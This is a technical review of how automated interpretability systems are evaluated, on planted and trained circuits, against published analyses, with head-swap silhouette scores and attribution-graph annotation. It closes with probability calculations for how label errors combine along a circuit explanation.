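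A more important reason is that HyVE also has the input–output examples when it describes the task, and they override its findings about the mechanism. One network turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. Someone who knew nothing about its mechanism might guess that it multiplies each number by three, or by the length of the list. A second example with a different length would show which is right. The network's first MLP layer computes the length, but one hypothesis in the study was that the layer applies a non-linear transformation to each token. That hypothesis doesn't help identify the task, which can be worked out from the examples alone.

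A summary of a whole circuit can also be correct when the descriptions of its parts contain errors. The description of the running-fraction head lost half its marks for falsely claiming that the head attends mainly to the x's, but anyone who read that description would still identify the task correctly.

Some of Gemini's correct task descriptions are very likely based on imperfect descriptions of the components. At least about 67 of its 163 component descriptions fell short of full marks, while it misidentified the task in about 14 circuits. If all the imperfect descriptions belonged to those 14 circuits, the circuits would need an average of nearly five components each, but the benchmark average is 1.94. Researchers could settle this by reporting how many of the circuits with a correct task description also have a correct description of every component.

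HyVE's work on the components improves its accuracy with some models. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, Gemini's task accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.69 and Claude's from 0.75 to 0.65, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen lost a few points at most. Removing the observation stage instead lowered Claude's accuracy to 0.57. Qwen was given the same examples as the other models but identified only a quarter of the tasks, so not every model can easily identify a task from the examples.

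Both reduced versions still had the examples, so they don't show how well a model would do with the examples alone. The task score also seems to depend only loosely on the quality of the component descriptions, because Claude Code matched HyVE on tasks but described the components less well. A better test of the circuit explanation would give another language model the component descriptions, without any examples, and ask it to work out the task. The model could then succeed only if the descriptions contained enough information about the mechanism.

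### A circuit that nobody planted

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on the circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Mamidanna and colleagues identified this circuit in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models, so those models are less likely to have memorised it. There was no program to use as an answer key, so Khan and colleagues worked out the role of each of ten components through their own interventions, using 99 prompts that Llama answered correctly.

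One attention head carries the first number to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the answer. Zeroing this head's output there reduces accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another head carries the second number, and zeroing it reduces accuracy to 37%. A main head and two backups carry the third number. Zeroing the main head reduces accuracy to 75%, zeroing the first backup as well reduces it to 41%, and zeroing all three reduces it to 12%. Removing one MLP layer reduces accuracy to 74%.

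The other four components hardly matter, and the researchers deliberately kept them as decoys. They look important under the logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were the model's final prediction. For example, the output of the last MLP layer has the correct answer among its top five predictions on 57% of prompts, but zeroing this layer reduces accuracy only to 99%.

Three people rated the descriptions, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

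| Language model | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the planted circuits but by far the worst of the Llama circuit. It often described a component as causing the answer just because the answer was visible in the component's output. This mistake probably matters little on the planted circuits, where nearly every component to be explained plays a real role in the program. In the Llama circuit, four of the ten components to be explained played no real role. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that success on planted circuits may not carry over to a trained one.

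The reference for the Llama circuit is also a weaker standard than a known program. It comes from the same kinds of intervention that HyVE can run, so an effect that those interventions miss could be absent from both the reference and the explanation. The eight Claude descriptions counted as correct agree with a careful human analysis, but that analysis could be wrong.

### Are planted circuits too short?

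An explanation of a chain also has to describe the links between its parts, and the circuits in AgenticInterpBench have few links. If every circuit were a simple chain, the 163 components in 84 circuits would have only 79 links, less than one per circuit on average. Many of the programs have a single step, such as squaring a number or checking whether it is prime. The largest circuit has ten components, but the average is 1.94, so the scores provide little evidence about explanations of long chains.

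One InterpBench model, which names the person who receives something, has a longer chain of steps. One step finds the repeated name, the next passes it on, and the last suppresses it so that the model outputs the other name. Khan and colleagues left this circuit out because the language models might have memorised published accounts of it.

More recent work has added to the collection without solving this problem. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied strict interchange intervention training to 30 more compiled models, but only 8 of the resulting models passed their check and entered the benchmark. They use the benchmark to test methods for finding a circuit's connections, not for explaining them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers larger circuits, with a median of 12 neurons across 15 prompts. It found them by ablation in a small trained language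 model, so it can report how faithful a circuit is, but there is no program that gives each neuron's role.

### Are they too clean?

A planted mechanism could also be easier to explain than one that a network learned by itself. As one of two pieces of evidence that their models are realistic, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one layer of the running-fraction model with the distribution in a network trained in the ordinary way. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the planted model and 6.87 for the compiled one. This comparison is limited, because randomly shuffling a network's weights would destroy the mechanism without changing the distribution.

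The other comparison is more relevant because it concerns what the networks do. Gupta and colleagues ran the circuit-finding tool ACDC on several models at a range of thresholds and replaced the output of every node it rejected with that node's average. They measured how closely each model's accuracy followed that of an ordinarily trained network. Over five tasks, the correlation was 0.80 for planted models and 0.57 for compiled ones, so planted models respond to this analysis more like ordinarily trained networks than compiled models do.

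Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, with a KL divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support strong claims, but there may be a real trade-off. Ordinary training allows a network to spread a computation over many parts and keep backups, as Llama does with the third number. The strictness loss discourages this so that researchers know where the mechanism is.

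The planted models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they matched perfectly. This could explain why a simple gradient-based method for finding circuits did badly on them. ADAG also relies on gradients, so a pipeline like it could fail on a planted model for a reason that wouldn't affect it on Llama. Each planted model also performs only one small task, so its parts, unlike a language model's neurons, don't have to serve many purposes.

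Some learned mechanisms resemble RASP programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs and used interventions to search for a short part of the program that was enough to do the task. They often found simple programs in networks that generalized to inputs longer than those in training. This makes planted circuits a reasonable model of how small transformers solve algorithmic tasks, but it is not evidence about how models recall facts or write verse.

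Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. The same requirement seems right for planted models. A system that can't explain a circuit of two components is unlikely to explain one of two hundred, although it could conceivably fail on the small circuit because it depends on some property that only naturally trained networks have.

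### Is the program the only correct answer?

An explanation can differ from the source program and still be true of the network. Strict interchange intervention training constrains how an attention head's output affects the answer, but not how the head produces that output. The head that computes the running fraction probably does follow the program, because giving the x's extra weight would produce the wrong fraction. For example, counting the x twice in c, x, a would give 2/4 instead of 1/3. Other components may be able to produce the same effects in several ways, and the reference note describes only the one in the program.

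The even-or-odd network shows how this could lead to a wrong grade. If researchers planted the adding program, a network whose node stores only whether the first number is odd would have zero loss on all three terms, so training would not correct it. A system that correctly reported what the node stores would then lose marks for contradicting the program.

In a larger network, the planted mechanism might not produce the answer. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced the workings of two attention heads in a model the size of GPT-2 with short programs, then trained the whole model further until it reproduced the original behaviour exactly. They could remove both programs together without changing the model's decision on the task. The programs would describe those two heads perfectly but would be a wrong explanation of the model's decision.

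## Comparing with published human analyses, and scoring without a reference

When a network has learned its own mechanism, there is no program to compare an explanation with. The nearest substitute is a published human analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would explain six circuits from the literature the same way as the researchers who had studied them.

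| What the model has to do | Model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Finish a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the color of an object in a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
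| Name the object in a given box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studies one component at a time. It starts with results from ten prompts, proposes a few hypotheses about the component's role, and chooses the next experiments. It can see where a head attends, copy activations between prompts, and use the logit lens. It settles on a description after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls. Claude then uses these descriptions to sort the components into groups, and describes each group. A "one-shot" baseline receives results from the same tools and writes each description in a single pass, without choosing experiments.

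GPT-5 acts as the judge. It reads an explanation and picks the published group description that fits it best. Haklay and colleagues report three accuracies:

- the share of components whose own description leads the judge to the right published group
- the share of components in each of Claude's groups that belong to the published group the judge picked for it, averaged over the groups
- the share of components that end up together as they do in the published analysis, whatever anyone calls the groups

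As an invented example of the last measure, suppose the published groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and Claude's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Four of the five components fall in matching groups under the best pairing, so the accuracy is 80%.

Both systems did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. The agent had no consistent advantage over the baseline, despite making 6,382 tool calls in all.

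These accuracies also need their own baseline, because the judge has to pick one of the published groups even if none fits. In the box task, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a judge that always picked that group would be right 62.5% of the time. In the year task, one published group contains all the MLP layers and the other all the heads, so sorting the components by type would match the published grouping perfectly.

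### When the published label is the problem

A mismatch with the published label counts against the agent, but sometimes the label is wrong. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

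That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis. The earlier analysis also concerned one kind of prompt, on which the head might behave more regularly than in general text. But the agent's results make this less likely, because the agent started from prompts of that kind.

The box task raises the same doubt about a whole group of heads. According to the published analysis, in a prompt like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the", 40 "value fetcher" heads attend to the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and reported that 28 of them attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples. One head did so in 17% of examples, and the logit lens showed a wrong object from the prompt as its top prediction 66% of the time.

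A causal test gave more favorable results for the group. If a head helps produce the correct answer, replacing its value with one from another prompt should not make that answer more likely. For every head, the replacement raised the answer's probability by a percentage point or more in at most 18% of examples. But a head that did nothing would also pass this test. "Value fetcher" may be a reasonable name for the group but a poor description of many of its heads. If so, an agent that described those heads accurately would lose marks.

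Published groups can also be too similar for a judge to tell apart. In Pythia-160M, two of the seven groups consist of one head each, and their descriptions differ mainly in whether the head suppresses the right name or the wrong one. A description with no more detail than "reduces confidence in a name it attends to" would fit both, as well as a group of "negative name movers", and the judge would have to pick one.

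### The greater-than circuit seen through features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how hard it can be to interpret a disagreement. The reference is a 2023 analysis of the year task by Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, who found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained an imitation network with 589,824 features on the same model and built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The team then varied the start year and measured how much each influential feature promoted each possible answer.

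Several features looked like the published neurons, at least on text. For the feature that contributed most to the answer 18, "large number" would describe the effect on the output better than "greater than". "Greater than" is a natural label based on text, because the feature tends to be active just before later years in passages full of dates. But its effect on the output hardly depended on the start year. It promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, so it could promote 62 even when the war started in 1790. The two labels lead to almost the same prediction on the 1711 prompt, so telling them apart requires testing other start years.

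Other features were much narrower than the published neurons. One contributed only when the start year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. A feature that responded to odd start years promoted even answers. In ordinary text, the same feature is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets this as a general sense of opposition.

None of this settles which account is right. The earlier analysis could have missed the odd-and-even feature, or the imitation network could be splitting one comparison into many special cases. The choice of features also matters, because Goodfire selected them using a single prompt and then picked the clearest ones by hand, whereas the 2023 analysis combined many prompts. Goodfire also measured each feature's contribution in isolation, with a technique designed for ordinary transformers, and didn't test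 the features by intervening on them. The scoring method of Haklay and colleagues gives the judge no option for a new finding, so a correct description of the odd-and-even feature could only count as a match for one of the two published groups.

### The same answer from better or worse research

The agent often designed sensible experiments that the baseline could not. After seeing prompts in which John gives a drink to someone, it tested whether the head needed a verb of giving by trying "Sarah talked to". It also tried sentences with three people, and sentences about a company and its client. The accuracies don't reflect the quality of these experiments, because they compare only the final descriptions.

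They can also hide a faulty conclusion. The published analysis calls head 9.9 in GPT-2 small a "name mover", which copies the recipient's name to the end of the prompt. In an example from Haklay and colleagues, the agent concluded that the head picks the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which agrees with the published role. But it also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of the name, because copying the head's activations from another prompt did not transfer specific names. This conflicts with the idea that the head copies a name. A judge choosing among six groups would very likely still pick the name movers, and the conflict would not affect the score.

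One remedy is to grade the research as well as the result. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, a system in development that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings generalise. Bai proposes that agents record their work in a shared format so readers can check whether the results support the claims. A well-conducted study can still reach a false conclusion, so these checks complement a test of the explanation itself.

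### Remembering and guessing

The published analyses may have been in Claude's training data. To test this, Haklay and colleagues told Claude what the circuit for the name task is called, gave it one example sentence, and asked which heads were involved and what they did. Claude had no access to GPT-2, experimental results or the web.

Its printed answer identifies 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number and gives their correct roles. It omits the two negative name movers and adds two wrong heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though with more mistakes.

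This was easy to miss in the main experiment. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, although the baseline called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly. A researcher who checked only for copied phrases or suspiciously high scores might have concluded that there was no problem.

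A model can also guess an explanation it has never read. When asked about the box task, Claude said in every run that it didn't know the circuit. It still proposed that the network would link each object to its box, work out which box the question is about, find that box in the text and copy the object, which is broadly what the published analysis found. Claude also guessed that the last step happens in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29 of Llama 7B. That error is understandable because the question hadn't named the model, but it shows that a model can guess a mechanism well without knowing the network. In the main experiment, the agent already has the locations and needs only the roles.

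To test whether Claude was using its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues spoiled the results of its experiments by degrees. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the real ones:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude receives the real results at $\alpha=0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha=1$. If it were simply reciting the published roles, the noise would make little difference. On the name task, accuracy barely changed at moderate noise but fell substantially for both systems once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so pure recitation cannot explain the scores.

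The stretch below 0.7 could be flat because memory is filling in for the spoiled evidence, or because the evidence is still usable. Suppose a head gives one name 0.8 of its attention and ten other tokens 0.02 each. At $\alpha=0.7$, if the shuffling moves the 0.8 to a different token, the right name has 0.25 and the wrong token has 0.57. This is misleading on one prompt, but if the wrong token changes from prompt to prompt while the right name keeps its 0.25, the pattern is still visible across ten prompts.

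The drop at high noise doesn't show that Claude worked out the roles from clean evidence either. Claude was told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed the shuffled results even when they contradicted what it remembered. With clean results, memory and evidence agree, so Claude could be using either or both. For example, it could recall a short list of possible roles and use the evidence to choose among them.

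In a more direct test, researchers could give Claude the real results for a name mover but label them with the number of a head that has a different published role. If Claude then described the published role for that number, it would suggest that Claude was relying on memory. This test wouldn't detect guessing; for that, researchers would need tasks with surprising mechanisms, or the networks with known programs described earlier.

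### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. Heads that do the same job should be interchangeable, so exchanging two heads within a good group should hardly affect the model.

An attention head has two sets of weights that one can swap separately. The KQ weights determine which tokens the head attends to, and the OV weights determine what it writes once it has attended to them. For each pair of heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, the researchers swap the KQ weights and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They do the same for the OV weights, and average the two:

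$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities before and after the swap are identical. These distances were measured on 40 examples per task.

The silhouette score then compares the distances within groups with those between groups. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

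$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$, the score is 0.75. If the distances were swapped, it would be −0.75, which suggests that the head belongs in a different group. The score of a grouping is the average over its heads.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best | Agreement with published groups (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
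| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.38 |

The published groups beat random ones on every task, which suggests that the distance measures something real. The last column gives a rank correlation, where a positive value means that runs with higher silhouette scores also tended to group the heads more like the published analysis. A researcher could therefore run the system several times and keep the result with the highest silhouette score, without a reference.

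The correlation in Pythia is close to zero. One likely reason is that four of its seven published groups contain only one head each, which has no partner to swap with. The table omits the year task, presumably because the method covers only heads and the published heads for that task form one group.

Even the published groups score far below 1, and those for the color task are barely above 0. On three tasks, the agent's best run beat the published groups. Some of that advantage is luck, because the best run was picked from several using this same score, but the agent may also have found a better grouping.

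The distance between two heads can be small even if they have different functions. If neither has much effect on the output, perhaps because other heads can compensate for them, swapping them will change little. The distance can also be large between heads with the same function if they are in different layers and need their input in different forms.

Most importantly, the silhouette score doesn't use the wording of the explanation. Renaming the name movers "punctuation heads" or exchanging the descriptions of any two groups would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't test claims about how one group acts on another. The swaps could still help test the wording if a simulator were given two heads' descriptions, without their numbers or groups, and predicted how much swapping the heads would change the output. Haklay and colleagues did not try this, and they present their score as a proof of concept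 that leaves several of the problems unsolved.

### Checking the text against the graph

It is easier to check whether an explanation correctly reports the graph it came from. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains attribution graphs to non-specialists. The application traces circuits in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 and uses a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to turn each graph into a short text.

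The same Qwen model then breaks its text into separate claims. A program checks claims about numbers, features and connections against the graph. Qwen reads the data and judges whether more general claims are plausible. For circuits, 297 of 308 claims (96.4%) pass in Eidt and Feldhus's table, although they describe these results as uniformly perfect.

This is good evidence that Qwen reads the graph accurately, but many of the claims that passed give little information about OLMo. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Qwen described the late layers as a "decision-making hub". The claim passed because late layers are generally supposed to bring information together, and it would presumably have passed for almost any prompt. Another claim, that high activations suggest the model is confident, passed on the same general principle, even though nobody measured confidence.

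Even the factual checks only compare the text with the graph. The program confirmed that a feature in layer 31 concerns "country names" by finding those words in the feature's label, which Qwen had also written, so a claim that matches a wrong label still passes. The graph may be wrong too, since it comes from a small imitation network with 512 features per layer. Eidt and Feldhus showed that ablating the traced features and paths affects the output much more than ablating random ones. That supports the choice of parts, but not what the text says they do. They also used fixed settings and strict rules to stop Qwen approving its own mistakes, but fixed settings make its verdicts repeatable without making them correct.

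### Finding the step that should be there

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* instead compares the annotation with a step the researchers expected in advance, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin. Its pipeline found that step in 97 of 100 prompts. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature but the pipeline left it out of its groups. In the third, the pruned graph had no such feature. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so they influence the output.

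The figure is weaker evidence of the annotator's ability, because GPT-5 mini could have inferred group names without using the feature descriptions. It also saw the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and "Texas" is easy to guess from "Dallas" and "Austin". The instructions forbade taking group names from the prompt or the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-5 mini followed them. A useful control would pair each prompt with feature descriptions from a different prompt, so that any "Texas" group that still appeared would be a guess.

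The same work compares the pipeline with people on 15 graphs that researchers had grouped by hand. For each group, a language model wrote a description and then tried to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to the group. With groups of similar size, it succeeded for 66.6% of the human groups and 80.8% of the pipeline's. This test favours the pipeline because the pipeline forms groups by reading feature descriptions, while people may also use the connections in the graph. When the test used passages of text instead of descriptions, the two scored almost the same, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

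For addition, comparison with earlier work reveals a problem that such scores miss. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts in Gemma 2 2B. A language model judged that only 12 of the 1,885 resulting supernodes had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names like "digit tokens" or "plus sign". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the score on the description test was 87%, compared with 10% for guessing. The groups were coherent and their descriptions recognisable, but they did not explain how the model adds. Gemma may not add in the same way as Claude, so it may not have the two paths, but names like "plus sign" wouldn't help anyone find out whether it does.

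## How label errors combine along a chain of steps

A pipeline can label most nodes well and still rarely produce an explanation in which every label is right. The Dallas explanation, for example, uses five labels: "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppose each is right with probability 0.9. This figure is only illustrative, because the measured error rates come from old models or from samples chosen for their failures, such as the 100 zero-scoring descriptions that Li and colleagues checked.

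Joint correctness is the event that every label is right at once. If $p_i$ is the probability that label $i$ is right, and the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all right})=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n$$

If each label is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that five labels are all right is $0.9^5\approx 0.59$. For ten labels it is 0.35, and for the 64 supernodes in ADAG's capitals circuit it would be about 1 in 850. For all five to be right with probability 0.9, each label would have to be right with probability 0.979.

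Label errors are independent if one label being wrong doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong. Independence is unlikely when one language model writes all the labels for the same prompt.

### What the separate probabilities leave open

If the labels' errors may not be independent, the five probabilities determine only a range for the probability that all five labels are right. The upper limit is the smallest $p_i$, because all five labels can be right only if that one is.

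For the lower limit, let $N$ be the number of wrong labels. The average of $N$ is the sum of the separate error probabilities, however the errors depend on one another, because averages always add. $N$ is at least 1 whenever anything is wrong, so the probability of at least one error can't exceed that average. Together,

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^n(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ P(\text{all right})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

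If five labels each have a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how their errors overlap. Suppose each label is wrong in 10 out of 100 explanations. If all the errors fall in the same 10 explanations, the other 90 are entirely right. If each label is wrong in a different 10, then 50 explanations contain one error each and the other 50 are entirely right.

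In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same limits for language models that answer a hard question by combining their own answers to easier ones. If each of ten parts is right 90% of the time, the combined answer could be right anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. In one experiment, models learned to find routes through grids of up to 13 rooms by training on combinations of their own routes through smaller grids. A model that initially solved 79.9% of single rooms ended up solving 19.4% of the larger grids, while one that initially solved 99.4% ended up solving 80.9%. The models trained repeatedly on their own answers, so this gap reflects errors they learned from those answers as well as the length of the chain.

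Combining correct parts can also introduce an error. Another of their tasks splits long additions into blocks and writes the block sums side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are both right, but the result is 33105 instead of 3405. The equivalent in a circuit is an explanation with correct labels and a wrong connection, such as a "Texas" node that doesn't in fact drive "say Austin". If $\epsilon$ is the probability that at least one label is wrong, and $\xi$ is the probability that the account would be wrong even with correct labels, then

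$$P(\text{account wrong})\le \epsilon+\xi$$

With five labels at 0.9 and an invented $\xi$ of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

### One misreading that spoils every label

Suppose that the labeller misreads the context in 8% of explanations and gets every label wrong. In the other 92%, each label is right with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. A single label is then right with probability $0.92\times0.98\approx0.90$, as before, but five labels are all right with probability

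$$0.92\times 0.98^5\approx 0.83$$

The table compares this invented case with independent errors and with the two limits.

| Number of labels | Independent errors | One shared misreading | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.90 |

All five labels in an explanation are more likely to be correct when errors come from a shared misreading than when they are independent, because many of the errors fall in the same few explanations. But those explanations are much harder to recognise as wrong. When errors are independent, 80% of the faulty explanations contain exactly one wrong label, which may well conflict with the four correct ones. With the shared misreading, nearly half of the faulty explanations have five wrong labels that are consistent with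 one another.

Using neighbours' labels to label a node can cause this kind of failure. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* first describes each feature from five passages and the words it promotes or suppresses, without the prompt. GPT-5 mini then names groups using the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt and the model's most likely answers. It processes the remaining features in batches of 50 and mostly assigns them to existing groups, because its instructions reserve new groups for rare cases. A final pass merges groups that mean the same thing in the context of the prompt. If the first reading of the prompt is wrong, the mistake can carry through every later step, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

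In one graph from that work, Gemma 2 2B continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The pipeline found groups of features about rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model write more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", which supports the river labels. But a labeller that took "Fork" to mean a fork in the road might label the features for tributaries "roads that divide", those for riverbanks "roadsides", and the last group "say a junction". These labels would fit the prompt, the answer and each other, so a reader checking the explanation for inconsistencies would find none.

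Hiding the context from the labeller is not a good general solution, because some nodes make sense only in context. For example, the role of the "say Austin" neuron for words ending in "un" is hard to guess without the prompt. The pipeline's developers would like it to use more context, including the connections between features. This could make individual labels more accurate but also make the remaining errors more likely to be shared.

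Arora and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having ADAG describe each supernode from its own inputs and outputs, without the other supernodes' labels. The same explainer still works from the same set of prompts, so it could make the same mistake several times. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses naming rules instead. For example, a feature that peaks just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)", whatever its neighbours are called. Because the rules are fixed, an attractive story can't influence the labels, but a bad rule will mislabel every node it applies to.

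Asking a second language model to check the labels helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. A model acting as judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

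Voting doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. These figures may not carry over to circuits, because labels are free text and can be wrong in many more ways.

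Agreement between two labellers is weaker evidence that a label is correct when their errors are correlated. In an invented example, each labeller is right on 90% of nodes. If their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong label in a third of the cases where both are wrong, 0.4% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If both are wrong on 6% of nodes, and they give the same wrong label in 60% of those cases, 4% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

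A check that doesn't depend on the labeller's reading is more informative when errors are shared. In the example with the 8% misreading, suppose an intervention shows that "Texas" is right. This rules out the misreading, so the other four labels are all right with probability $0.98^4\approx0.92$, compared with 0.66 if errors were independent. If "Texas" turns out to be wrong, there is an 81% chance that the whole reading is wrong, so it would be better to relabel the circuit than to replace one word.

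### Right conclusions from wrong labels

An explanation can lead to a correct conclusion even if some of its labels are wrong, which is partly why systems can identify a circuit's task better than they describe its components. Suppose node A suppresses node B, and B suppresses the answer, so A makes the answer more likely. A labeller who mistakenly writes "promotes" for both nodes will reach the same conclusion about A, because the two errors cancel. The explanation correctly predicts that ablating A makes the answer less likely, but wrongly predicts the same for B.

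More generally, take a chain that carries a yes-or-no result, where each wrong label flips the result. The end is right if the number of errors is even. If $q$ is the probability of an error at each step, and $r_n$ is the probability that the result is right after $n$ steps, then

$$r_n=(1-q)\,r_{n-1}+q\,(1-r_{n-1}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_n=\tfrac12\big(1+(1-2q)^n\big)$$

With the illustrative $q=0.1$ and five independent steps, the conclusion is right with probability 0.66. Explanations with no errors contribute 0.59 of this, and explanations with two errors contribute nearly all the rest. After ten steps, the probability falls to 0.55, barely better than chance.

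A correct conclusion is weaker evidence that every label is right when the chain is long. Among explanations with the right conclusion, 89% of those with five steps have every label right, compared with 63% of those with ten.

Errors seldom cancel when a node can take many values. Suppose a step can hold any of 50 states, and each error replaces the current state with one of the other 49 at random. With the same error rate, a five-step chain ends in the right state with probability 0.592, barely above the 0.590 probability that all five steps are correct. In their calculation for ten parts, Shin and colleagues rule out cancelling by assuming that a wrong part always makes the combined answer wrong. This assumption suits a chain of look-ups much better than a chain of nodes that promote or suppress one another.

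A circuit may also have parallel routes. Suppose an explanation describes two separate routes to "Austin", each with two labels that are right with probability 0.9. If errors are independent, at least one route has only correct labels with probability

$$1-(1-0.9^2)^2\approx0.96$$

One correctly labelled route is enough to conclude that the network has a route of the kind described. The claim that it has both routes requires all four labels to be correct, so it is right with probability only 0.66, even if the connections are correct. Shared errors make the second route less useful as a backup. With the earlier 8% chance of a misreading that spoils both routes, the probability that at least one is correctly labelled falls from 0.96 to 0.92.

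Other labels may not matter to the conclusion. For example, Llama's top answer doesn't seem to depend on the "state" group, so the conclusion would hold even if that label were wrong. If one of five labels doesn't matter, the conclusion needs only the other four, which are all right with probability 0.66, compared with 0.59 for all five. A researcher therefore has to state the conclusion before deciding which labels it needs. Otherwise, adding irrelevant nodes would make an explanation look less reliable, and deleting important ones would make it look more reliable.

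### Errors of degree

Many labels are slightly inaccurate rather than entirely right or wrong. For example, a label may lead a reader to expect a somewhat stronger response than the node gives. Each step can then add its own error and amplify or reduce the error carried over from earlier steps.

Let $x_i$ be the network's value at step $i$, which it computes with the rule $f_i$. Let $y_i$ be the value a reader gets by following the explanation from the beginning, using the described rule $g_i$. Then

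$$|x_i-y_i|\ \le\ |f_i(x_{i-1})-g_i(x_{i-1})|+|g_i(x_{i-1})-g_i(y_{i-1})|\ \le\ e_i+L_i\,|x_{i-1}-y_{i-1}|$$

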